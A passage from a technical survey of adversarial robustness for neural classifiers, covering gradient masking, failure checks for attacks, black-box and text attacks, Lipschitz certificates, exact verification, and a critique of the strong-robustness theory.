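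Scores change gradually because a network computes them from additions, multiplications and simple activation functions, most of which have a slope everywhere. The main exception is the ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which outputs max(z, 0). Its slope is 0 when z is negative and 1 when z is positive, but at z = 0 its graph has a kink with no single slope. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues, 2021) explains that any number from 0 to 1 is a legitimate choice for the slope at 0, and that the libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow use 0. The paper cites a theorem that the choice hardly ever matters, because the backward pass returns the true gradient everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The theorem is about a network's weights, but the same argument covers its inputs.

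An optimiser that lands exactly on a kink can still get a wrong gradient. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at x = 0 the software assigns each ReLU a slope of 0 and returns 0 for the whole function, so a gradient search that starts there never moves. Shifting the starting point by a tiny random amount avoids this.

Rounding makes landing exactly on a kink more common than the theorem suggests. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small network and ran the MNIST digits through each. With 32-bit numbers, the usual setting, changing the slope at zero from 0 to 1 altered some gradient for 40% of the sets. The change affected every set with 16-bit numbers and none with 64-bit numbers. A set counted as affected if the gradient changed for even one batch of digits, and such batches were rare, so kinks are probably only a minor problem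 for attackers.

The maximum over classes in L_f adds another kind of kink, wherever two rivals tie. Suppose the cat's score leads the dog's by 2 + 3η₁ − η₂ and the fox's by 2 − 3η₁ − η₂. L_f is the smaller lead, and both are 2 at η = 0. Software typically uses the gradient of one of the tied leads, say the lead over the dog. A downhill step of 0.1 times that gradient moves η to (−0.3, 0.1), where the lead over the dog is 1.0 and the lead over the fox is 2.8, so L_f falls to 1.0. Using the gradient of the lead over the fox would have lowered L_f by the same amount.

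A targeted attack can have trouble at such a tie, because it has to reduce the larger lead. Suppose that cat and dog both lead the target, fox, by the same two amounts. The same step then raises the larger lead from 2 to 2.8, and the next step reaches (0, 0.2), where both leads are 1.8. These two zigzag steps, each about 0.32 long, achieve no more than a direct move of 0.2.

### How confidence erases the gradient

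Cross-entropy can lose its gradient even where every score has one. For an input with original label c, the gradient of the loss −log p_c is

−(1 − p_c)∇f_c + Σ_{l≠c} p_l ∇f_l.

Each term contains a factor that shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident in c. The table shows the scores for cat, dog and fox multiplied by increasingly large numbers, which never changes the decision. The last column gives a loss that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to be unaffected by this rescaling.

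| Scores | Probability of a label other than cat | Logit margin | Difference-of-logits-ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.2, 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.8 | −0.53 |
| (20, 12, 5) | 0.0003 | 8 | −0.53 |
| (200, 120, 50) | about 10⁻³⁵ | 80 | −0.53 |
| (2000, 1200, 500) | about 10⁻³⁴⁷ | 800 | −0.53 |

Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. In the third row, p_c therefore rounds to exactly 1 and the term that would lower the cat's score disappears, leaving a tiny gradient that points in the wrong direction. In the last row, the rivals' probabilities are also too small to store, so the whole gradient is zero. An attack that uses only the gradient's signs can work with an entry of 10⁻³⁵, but the sign of zero is zero, so the image does not change.

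The gradient of the logit margin, ∇f_c − ∇f_l, contains no probabilities, so confidence does not erase it. It does grow with the scores. That makes no difference to an attack that normalises its steps, but it can upset one with a fixed multiplier, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mislead attacks on the margin too. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(f_c − max_{l≠c} f_l) / (f_(1) − f_(3)),

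where f_(1) and f_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is L_f. Multiplying all scores by the same number changes numerator and denominator equally, and adding a number to all of them changes neither. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and is positive only when it is wrong, so the attacker maximises it.

In a targeted attack, the numerator is f_c − f_t. If the target t ranked third, the numerator and denominator would be equal, and the loss would stay at −1 however the attacker changed the input. The targeted version therefore replaces f_(3) in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest scores.

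Croce and Hein show that vanishing gradients can make a network appear much more robust than it is. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, while a targeted APGD attack with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.2%. The targeted attack's extra computation does not explain the gap. When Croce and Hein divided the network's logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, an ordinary PGD attack with cross-entropy became far more effective. Another network's accuracy was 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the targeted attack.

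Such cases are extreme. Across 43 networks trained to resist infinity-norm attacks, APGD reduced average accuracy to 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit margin and 48.5% with DLR. Most of the improvement comes from replacing cross-entropy with the margin. Cancelling the scale, as DLR does, mainly protects against occasional large failures, since the margin did up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

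### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are of little use for finding them. This causes a measurement error, because the search stops at a positive value of L_f and the tester records the image as safe, even though the true minimum within the limit is negative. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) point out in *RobustBlack* that an attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. Masking pushes that bound further above the true robust accuracy.

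The problem first became widely known through defences against adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference relied on unusable gradients. Some contained steps without a derivative, and others added randomness that changed the gradient between runs. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that gradient masking can also be unintentional.

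In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found it in classifiers with no defence. Their networks classify greyscale images of ballot bubbles, 40 × 50 pixels in size, as filled or blank. One training set, Gray-B, contains 42,679 clearly blank or clearly filled bubbles, and the other, Gray-C, adds 423,703 artificial marks that are hard to classify. The researchers attacked 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that each network had classified correctly. The table shows the remaining accuracy for ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. The margin columns use only the numerator of the DLR loss, because the denominator needs a third-highest score and a task with two labels has none.

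| Limit ε | Gray-C, PGD, cross-entropy | Gray-C, APGD, cross-entropy | Gray-C, APGD, margin | Gray-B, PGD, cross-entropy | Gray-B, APGD, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 64/255 | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With a perturbation limit of 255/255, the attacker can set every pixel to any value, and so can turn a blank bubble into a filled one. Accuracy should therefore be 0%, but PGD left it at 16.6%. Most people would relabel a bubble altered that much, so this setting tests the search rather than the classifier's security.

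The constant 16.6% suggests that PGD never got started on about a sixth of the images. A separate count supports this, since the Gray-C network's gradient was exactly zero at the first step for 179 of 1,000 bubbles. For the Gray-B network, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to rounding. For one image the two logits were 49.2 and −48.6, which gave the wrong label a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. 32-bit floating point can store a number that small only with reduced precision, and in their calculation it became zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ and a usable gradient.

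A network can mask its gradients and still be robust. Both networks looked more robust than they were when attacked with the cross-entropy loss, but the Gray-B network withstood the margin attack almost perfectly up to 16/255, while the Gray-C network failed completely at 4/255. Only an effective search can show whether a network that masks its gradients is also robust.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

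*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) raises the same question about a new way of training. The networks guessed the label of each training image, with half of the guesses made at random, and were rewarded for correct guesses. Standard training uses the correct label directly. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this new way classified 88.5% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.7% for an ordinarily trained one. After 250 steps of PGD with a 2-norm limit of 7, these accuracies fell to 55.8% and 5.0%.

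PGD worked poorly on the reinforcement-trained network because successive attack gradients pointed in inconsistent directions. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8 on the ordinary network, but on the reinforcement-trained network it was low and sometimes fell to about −0.2, where one step partly undid another.

These measurements could mean either that the network is robust or that the search is difficult. For the limit of 7, transferred examples show that the search was difficult. The reinforcement-trained network's accuracy fell to 8.3% when Zou and colleagues tested it on the images that had fooled the ordinary network. Those images stayed within the same limit, so PGD had overstated the reinforcement-trained network's robust accuracy by at least 47 points.

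A limit of 7 is very large for such small photographs, but the paper's own figures show that the network was not robust at several smaller limits either. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each of them by at most 8/255 gives a 2-norm of at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Every perturbation that an infinity-norm attack finds at 8/255 is therefore also allowed under a 2-norm limit of 2. The table uses this conversion to compare the two attacks on the reinforcement-trained network.

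| Infinity-norm limit | Largest possible 2-norm | Accuracy left by infinity-norm PGD | 2-norm limit | Accuracy left by 2-norm PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.3% | 1.0 | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 65.5% |

Although the 2-norm attack had more freedom in every row, it found far fewer adversarial examples. Zou and colleagues suggest that taking only the sign of each gradient entry discards much of the information that the training disrupts.

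Other attacks also show little difference between the two networks. Infinity-norm PGD at 8/255 left the ordinary network at 13.4%, close to the 15.8% in the table, and Square, which uses no gradients, left 11.6% and 12.0%. The cross-entropy part of AutoAttack left 15.4% and 16.7%. (AutoAttack should be stronger than plain PGD but left the ordinary network with a higher accuracy, so the two tests probably used different limits.)

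The evidence therefore shows that nearly all of the 50-point advantage came from making the search harder rather than from robustness. Zou and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, though they still see a practical benefit in making PGD fail. That benefit is probably small, since an attacker can train an ordinary network and transfer adversarial examples from it.

The results for reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training are harder to dismiss. This combination kept 32.4% accuracy under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Some of the gain may be real, but PGD exaggerated it, since accuracy was 48.6% under PGD and as low as 22.6% on transferred examples. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, ordinary adversarial training did slightly better under one of the attacks in AutoAttack.

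### Checking whether a search has failed

Some checks on an attack follow from the definition of the problem. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. Yet in the ballot study, a cross-entropy attack left another network, VGG-16, with 0% accuracy at a limit of 64/255 and 45.3% with no effective limit. An attack without a limit should always succeed if the classifier gives more than one label.

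Other checks for gradient masking compare the results of different attacks. Many small steps should do at least as well as one large step, and an attack with full access to the network should do at least as well as one without. If attacks without access succeed where those with access fail, that is a strong indication of masking, according to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020). In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient attack reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 32.3%, while the gradient-free Square attack reduced it to 20.4%. Random sampling should also find no adversarial examples near an image on which a gradient search has failed.

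*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a defense that passes these checks. The network's accuracy was 76.8% after one step of PGD and 44.8% after 40 steps. Doubling the perturbation limit three times from 8/255 reduced accuracy to 26.6%, 14.7% and 8.1%, and a practically unlimited attack reduced it to 0%. Transferred examples were weaker than direct attacks, and 100,000 random points around each image that had survived attack produced no errors. The paper concludes that its method does not use gradient masking.

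*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this conclusion goes too far, because these symptoms are common in masked models but not universal, so a model without them may still be masked. For example, the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy under 2-norm PGD fell steadily as the limit grew, as it should, and only a comparison with other attacks exposed the problem.

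Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look inside the search instead of only at its final score. Their software gives a warning in six situations:

- The gradient is exactly zero, or computing it produces an error.
- The loss is erratic. The software draws 100 random points within a 2-norm of 0.001 of the image and checks whether the loss differs by 10% or more on average.
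- The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that was not one. PGD code in the four most widely used Python libraries had this fault.
- The search stopped too early, because the best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps. Two published evaluations had used only 7 and 10 steps.
- The attack fooled a simplified copy of the model but not the model itself.
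- The attack failed even with no limit on the perturbation.

Each warning has a different fix, such as more steps or another loss. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known faults but cannot prove that a program has none. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave guidelines for testing defences, but Pintor and colleagues count 13 later defences whose published tests still overstated their robustness.

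### Searching with scores only

An attacker who can observe scores but not gradients can estimate the gradient by changing each entry of x slightly in turn and measuring how much the margin changes. For the cat image, which has 268,203 entries, this takes 268,204 queries. A backward pass gives the same information with about as much computation as a few queries. Practical attacks therefore estimate only part of the gradient at a time, or do without it.

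Square uses no gradients. It changes a randomly chosen square of the image, keeps the change if the loss improves, and otherwise tries another square. It can get past kinks and flat spots in the loss that would stop a gradient search, but most of its trials don't improve the loss. On the most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's comparison, Square reduced accuracy to 66.6% with 5,000 queries, while the targeted DLR attack reduced it to 59.5%. On an ImageNet network, the figures were 46.8% and 27.7%. Square did better on handwritten digits, where it was the best or joint best of the four attacks in AutoAttack on all nine networks.

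Rounding can also make this kind of search fail. If the classifier reports probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0, small changes to the image produce no visible change in the scores.

### Searching with decisions only

If the classifier returns only a label, the attacker learns only the sign of L_f. Images close to the original all get the same label, so the search has to start elsewhere. A common method starts from an image that already gets another label, such as a photograph of a dog, and blends it with the original image of a cat. A binary search over the blends locates the boundary between labels to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images after ten queries.

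From there, the attacker tries small random shifts. Those that give the wrong label tend to lie on the far side of the boundary, and their average direction gives an estimate of which way the boundary faces. The attacker uses this estimate to move along the boundary towards the original image, then repeats the halving. Djilani and colleagues list several attacks that need only labels, including HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT.

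Each query yields at most a yes or a no, so estimating a direction well takes many queries, and the search may settle on a part of the boundary that is not the nearest. People also give labels instead of scores, so in principle the same procedure could trace a human oracle's boundary, but it would need a person willing to answer that many questions.

Transferring examples from a substitute model needs no queries to the target during the search, but it depends on the two models having similar weaknesses. Djilani and colleagues report that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, succeeded on 87.4% of images against an undefended ImageNet network but only 2.2% against an adversarially trained one. Using robust networks as substitutes raised success rates against robust targets by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Although a successful transfer attack proves that the target is vulnerable,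 a failed one is weak evidence of robustness because the substitute may have different weaknesses.

### Searching over words

Text poses a different difficulty because its inputs are discrete. A language classifier first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the scores have a gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient nearly always leads to a point that is not the embedding of any word.

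The attacker can still use the gradient to rank substitutes. If v is the embedding of the current word and v′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then under a linear approximation the margin changes by (v′ − v)·∇L. One backward pass is enough to rank every replacement for every word. But the embeddings of different words can be far apart, and the approximation is unreliable over large distances, so the attacker has to test the highest-ranked candidates on the real classifier.

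Without gradients, the attacker tests the substitutes directly. A sentence of 20 words with 50 possible replacements for each has 1,000 variants that differ by one word, but about 10³⁴ variants in all. A greedy search tests the 1,000, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, and continues with the remaining 19 words. It will miss two replacements that fool the classifier together if neither helps much alone. GeneticAttack can find some of these pairs by recombining a population of candidate texts, which helps explain why it performs slightly better than TextFooler's search but needs far more queries.

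## When no adversarial example exists

An attack may find nothing, the linearised problem may have no solution, and the true problem may have no solution. Only in the last of these cases is the classifier safe within the limit. Suppose an input has a single entry, the classifier's margin is

L_f(η) = 1 − η − 10η²,

and the attacker may use any η between −0.3 and 0.3. At η = 0.3 the margin is 1 − 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.2, so an adversarial example exists.

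The linearised problem has no solution, because near zero the margin is roughly 1 − η, which stays at or above 0.7 within the limit. This estimate puts the label change at η = 1, but the true margin reaches zero at about 0.27. A gradient search can also miss the solution. The margin peaks at η = −0.05, so a search with a random start at −0.1 decreases the margin by moving left and stops at −0.3, where the margin is still 0.4.

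The linear estimate can also err the other way. If the margin is 1 − η + 10η², the estimate is again 1, but the margin never falls below 0.975, so no change of any size alters the label.

Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, stress that an attack that finds nothing gives no information about whether an adversarial example exists. This is a little too strong. A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists, but it is some evidence of robustness if the same attack breaks most similar networks. Nobody can check every possibility, since even one handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours within the perturbation limit. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a lower bound has to come from proofs of safety ("certificates"). An input may still be safe even if it can't be certified.

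### A guarantee from bounded gradients

A proof that no adversarial example exists must bound how fast the margin can fall anywhere in the allowed region. In the example, the slope is −1 − 20η, so its magnitude is at most 11 for |η| ≤ 0.5. The margin starts at 1, so it cannot reach zero before η = 1/11, or about 0.09.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a general version for classifiers with continuously differentiable scores. Let B(x, R) be the set of inputs within a p-norm distance R of x. The classifier keeps its label c under every perturbation with a p-norm below

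max_{R>0} min { R, min_{l≠c} [f_c(x) − f_l(x)] / max_{y∈B(x,R)} ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_l(y)‖_q }.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + η. The total change in f_c − f_l is the integral of its slope along that line. By the definition of the dual norm, the score difference can fall by at most ‖η‖_p times the largest gradient norm along the line. To change the label, η has to reduce the initial difference to zero, which gives the fraction in the formula. The R before the fraction is necessary because the bound on the gradients holds only inside the ball.

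The theorem's guarantee depends on R, which the user may choose. In the example, R = 0.5 gives a guarantee of 1/11. A smaller ball excludes the steepest slopes. At R = 0.2 the slope is at most 5, so the guarantee is 1/5 = 0.2. This is the best this theorem can give here, and it is not far below the true value of 0.27. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere and the guarantee is exact.

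The hard part is bounding the largest gradient norm in the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. A method that needs less computation uses one bound for the whole input space, called a Lipschitz constant, which is at most the product of the layers' own constants. In their experiments, the guarantees from this global bound were on average between 13% and 69% as large as those from the local bound. They expected global bounds to be too coarse for deep networks.

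### Networks built to be certified

For ordinary networks they were probably right. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the product is 1,024, but perhaps no pair of inputs is stretched nearly that much. Researchers have since designed networks for which the product is tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers built from orthogonal matrices, which leave all 2-norm distances unchanged, so the bound is 1 however many layers there are.

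If K limits how fast the margin can change, every perturbation with a 2-norm below L_f(x, 0)/K is harmless. The same calculation gave a safe limit for the oracle, but the designer of the network knows K, while nobody knows the corresponding constant for people. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, points out that computing the certificate takes only one forward pass.

The CIFAR-10 network in the table has 512 million parameters and was trained with extra, artificially generated images. The two ImageNet networks have 2 billion parameters each, and Hu and colleagues trained them separately for the two radii.

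| Images | 2-norm radius | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, the best earlier network of this kind in their comparison reached 14.2%, so this is an improvement. But the radii are small. A 2-norm of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, changes each value by about two-thirds of one brightness level.

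*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names one other leading method for the 2-norm, randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Randomised smoothing gives a probabilistic guarantee, whereas a Lipschitz certificate holds with certainty.

### Exact verification

These certificates can fail even when the input is safe. An exact verifier runs until it finds a proof or a counterexample. For ReLU networks, it uses the fact that each ReLU is linear on either side of zero.

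Suppose the margin is L_f(η) = 1 − ReLU(2η) − ReLU(−2η), with |η| ≤ 0.4. Each ReLU outputs at most 0.8. Bounding the two separately gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is negative and so doesn't rule out an adversarial example. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. If η ≥ 0, ReLU(−2η) is zero and the margin is at least 0.2. If η ≤ 0, ReLU(2η) is zero and the margin is again at least 0.2. Together, the two cases prove that no adversarial example exists.

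Every undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce about a billion. The best verifiers use tight bounds to settle most cases early, but no method is likely to be fast on every network, because a network can encode 3-SAT. This is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, a single ReLU can test that clause: ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more ReLUs per variable can detect values strictly between 0 and 1. The network then has an input with the required output exactly when the clauses have a solution. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would prove P = NP.

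*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 test problems built this way. Eleven teams entered the competition in 2026, up from the eight reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

Trained classifiers may be easier to verify than the worst case. The next table gives results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, was run on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

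| Images and infinity-norm limit | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

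An undecided image may or may not have an adversarial example. At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%. The wide network may be more robust than the standard one, even though its lower bound is lower.

At a limit of 8/255, few images are undecided, but only about 35% are provably safe. The best networks in the comparison by Scionis and colleagues kept 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. Those are different networks, and most of the gap seems to come from training for certification, which leaves a network with only 57% accuracy before any attack.

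Ladner and colleagues picked 60 of these problems for the competition, favouring slow ones, and the winner solved 38. On 200 CIFAR-100 photographs, with networks of 17 and 19 convolutional layers, the winner found 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples and left 40 cases undecided, taking up to 100 seconds on each. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this set of problems, had already removed the images that a simpler method, CROWN, could verify. The competition also included vision transformers, but with only two or three layers and a limit of 1/255.

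The reliability of a proof also depends on the software that produces it. In the regular part of the 2026 competition, the winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, another verifier gave 94 such answers, and an unfinished one gave 955. One set of problems contains hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, to catch verifiers that "prove" false statements. Rounding is another source of error, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while networks compute with rounded ones. Different software can give the same input different labels when the input is very close to a decision boundary.

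### What safety would mean with an oracle

All these proofs concern the norm-bounded problem and contain no term for L_g. A certificate does not cover a recoloured cat if the change exceeds the norm bound. Within the bound, it may guarantee a wrong answer, as it did for the network that provably kept its original answers on digits that people had relabelled.

In the original problem, with L_g and no norm bound, η can be any vector, so a single picture of a cat that the classifier mislabels provides a solution for every other picture of a cat. The problem therefore has no solution for cats only if the classifier recognises every possible picture of a cat, apart from ties. Ruling out solutions for all labels would require a perfect classifier.

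That is too strict to be a useful test of robustness. Wang and colleagues kept a distance limit in their definition, measured in the oracle's features, so they could ask when a classifier is safe from changes that are small by that measure.

### Strong-robustness

Wang and colleagues call a classifier f₁ strong-robust if, for almost all pairs of inputs x and x′,

P( f₁(x) = f₁(x′) | f₂(x) = f₂(x′), d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ ) > 1 − τ.

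Here f₂ is the oracle, d₂ is its distance between extracted features, and τ is a small probability (η in the paper). If the oracle gives two inputs the same label and they are close under d₂, the classifier should almost always give them the same label too.

They split the classifier in the same way as the oracle, with g₁ for the step that extracts features and d₁ for the distance between them. Their central theorem is that f₁ is strong-robust if and only if inputs that are close for the oracle are also close for the classifier:

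d₂(g₂(x), g₂(x′)) < δ₂ implies d₁(g₁(x), g₁(x′)) < δ₁.

The theorem assumes that the classifier is "continuous almost everywhere", which they take to mean that inputs within δ₁ of each other get the same label, except with probability zero. The "if" half then follows at once, because inputs close for the oracle are close for the classifier and therefore get the same label. (They call the condition a "finer topology" for the classifier. In standard usage, it is the oracle's topology that is finer.)

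Wang and colleagues' best-known corollary is that a classifier with even one unnecessary feature is not strong-robust. If the classifier uses all of the oracle's features and at least one more, an attacker can change the extra feature while the oracle's distance between the original and altered inputs stays at zero. Their example is the two PDF classifiers that Xu and colleagues always managed to evade. These relied on superficial features unrelated to whether a file is malicious, such as whether it had a long comment section.

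A linear classifier with two features shows how this works. Let x₁ measure a file's harmful behaviour and x₂ the length of its comments. The oracle considers only behaviour, so for a malicious file L_g = x₁. In the training data, malicious files happen to have the values (1, 1) and harmless ones (−1, −1). A classifier with the margin

L_f = x₁ + 3x₂

gets all of them right. For the malicious file (1, 1), L_f is 4. An attacker who shortens the comments until x₂ = −0.5 lowers L_f to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while L_g remains 1. The file is still malicious and the classifier now passes it.

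Wang and colleagues distinguish four cases by the features that the classifier uses. The last column applies them to the PDF example.

| Case | Features used | Strong-robust? | Can be accurate? | PDF classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Some unnecessary ones, but not all necessary ones | No | No | Uses only comment length |
| II | All necessary ones and some unnecessary ones | No | Yes | Uses both features |
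| III | Exactly the oracle's features | Yes | Yes | Uses only behaviour |
| IV | Only some of the oracle's features | Yes | No | Uses neither and always gives the same answer |

"Accurate" has to mean accurate on all possible files. A classifier that uses only comment length is as accurate on the training data as one that uses only behaviour, so testing on files from the same source would not show which one is safe.

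### Where the theory fails

The proof of the theorem's "only if" half has a gap because it assumes that inputs far apart in the classifier's features get different labels, which does not follow from continuity. Wang and colleagues themselves call a classifier that always gives the same answer strong-robust, yet such a classifier could extract unnecessary features and ignore them.

The corollary depends on this step, so it is too strong as stated. If the PDF classifier's margin were x₁ + 0.1x₂, an attacker would have to push x₂ below −10 to get the file (1, 1) past the classifier. If x₂ can only range from −1 to 1, the margin never falls below 0.9, so the unnecessary feature does not make this file vulnerable. An unnecessary feature makes an input vulnerable only if its weight and range are together large enough to change the classifier's decision.

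A second problem is the fixed distance. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the oracle's boundary is at 0, the classifier's is at 0.5, and δ₂ = 0.1. Both use the same single feature, so this is case III, and the classifier is continuous everywhere except at 0.5. Of the random pairs less than 0.1 apart with the same oracle label, about 2.6% get different labels from the classifier. According to Wang and colleagues, that share can only be 0% or 100%. Continuity guarantees a safe distance around each input that isn't on the classifier's boundary, but that distance shrinks to zero as the input approaches 0.5, so no single δ₁ works for all inputs.

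The definition also counts random pairs, but attackers do not choose at random. In the same example, an attacker can cross the boundary from any input between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 10% of all inputs. With many dimensions, the difference can be far larger. In Wang and colleagues' test of a deep residual network, randomly raising or lowering every colour value by one brightness level left accuracy at 94.1%, but the fast gradient sign method reduced it to 58.3% with changes of the same size. A probability over random pairs can miss this weakness almost entirely. Wang and colleagues also propose a better measure, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, counted as δ₂ if none is closer. In the one-dimensional example, this average divided by δ₂ is 0.95, and a value of 1 would mean complete safety.

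Another corollary, which they summarise as "norm doesn't matter", covers a classifier and an oracle that use the same features but measure distance with different norms. They conclude that the classifier is strong-robust, because all norms on a finite list of numbers define the same topology. That is true, but it only means that each norm is at most some constant times the other. For n numbers,

‖v‖_∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √n ‖v‖_∞,

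and for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph √n is about 55. A classifier that is safe against every change with a 2-norm of up to 0.5 is therefore guaranteed safe against infinity-norm changes of only 0.009, or about 2.3/255. If the oracle regards everything up to 8/255 as close, most of that range has no guarantee.

Real certificates show the same loss. Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a 2-norm radius of 108/255, which converts to an infinity-norm limit of just under 2/255. Direct verification at 2/255 proved 66.0% of images safe on a network trained for the infinity-norm. A linear classifier on raw pixels is an even simpler counterexample to the corollary. It can use the same features as an oracle that compares pixels by the infinity-norm, yet thousands of pixel changes of 8/255 each can still add up to a different label.

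### Do classifiers rely on features that people ignore?

The theory implies that a classifier's features should change only when the oracle's do. Wang and colleagues tried to achieve this by training a CIFAR-10 network to give each photograph and a randomly perturbed copy similar internal features. Under the fast gradient sign method at 10/255, its accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 20.9% for the ordinary network, and its accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack rose only from 91.5% to 92.8%, while adversarial training reached 95.6%. A single gradient step is a weak test, so masked gradients might explain part of the CIFAR-10 gain. The training also treated images that differ by small pixel noise as "close for the oracle", so it still used a norm to approximate the oracle.

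Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, provided much stronger evidence that classifiers use features people ignore. They altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph slightly so that a trained network gave it a randomly chosen label, then stored it under that label. To people, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats. But a new network trained only on these pictures classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned mainly from faint patterns that people overlook but that help predict the label in real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features.

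This supports the corollary's premise that a classifier can be accurate while depending on features the oracle does not need. It also fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn similar unnecessary features. But it does not show that one unnecessary feature is enough to destroy robustness.

Such features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. In a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them in the same way learned almost nothing useful about ordinary photographs, so these perturbations apparently depended on quirks of one network. Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness under other training methods, such as learning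 to fill in hidden parts of an image, while robust features remain useful. Some "unnecessary features" may therefore depend more on how we train classifiers than on the photographs themselves.
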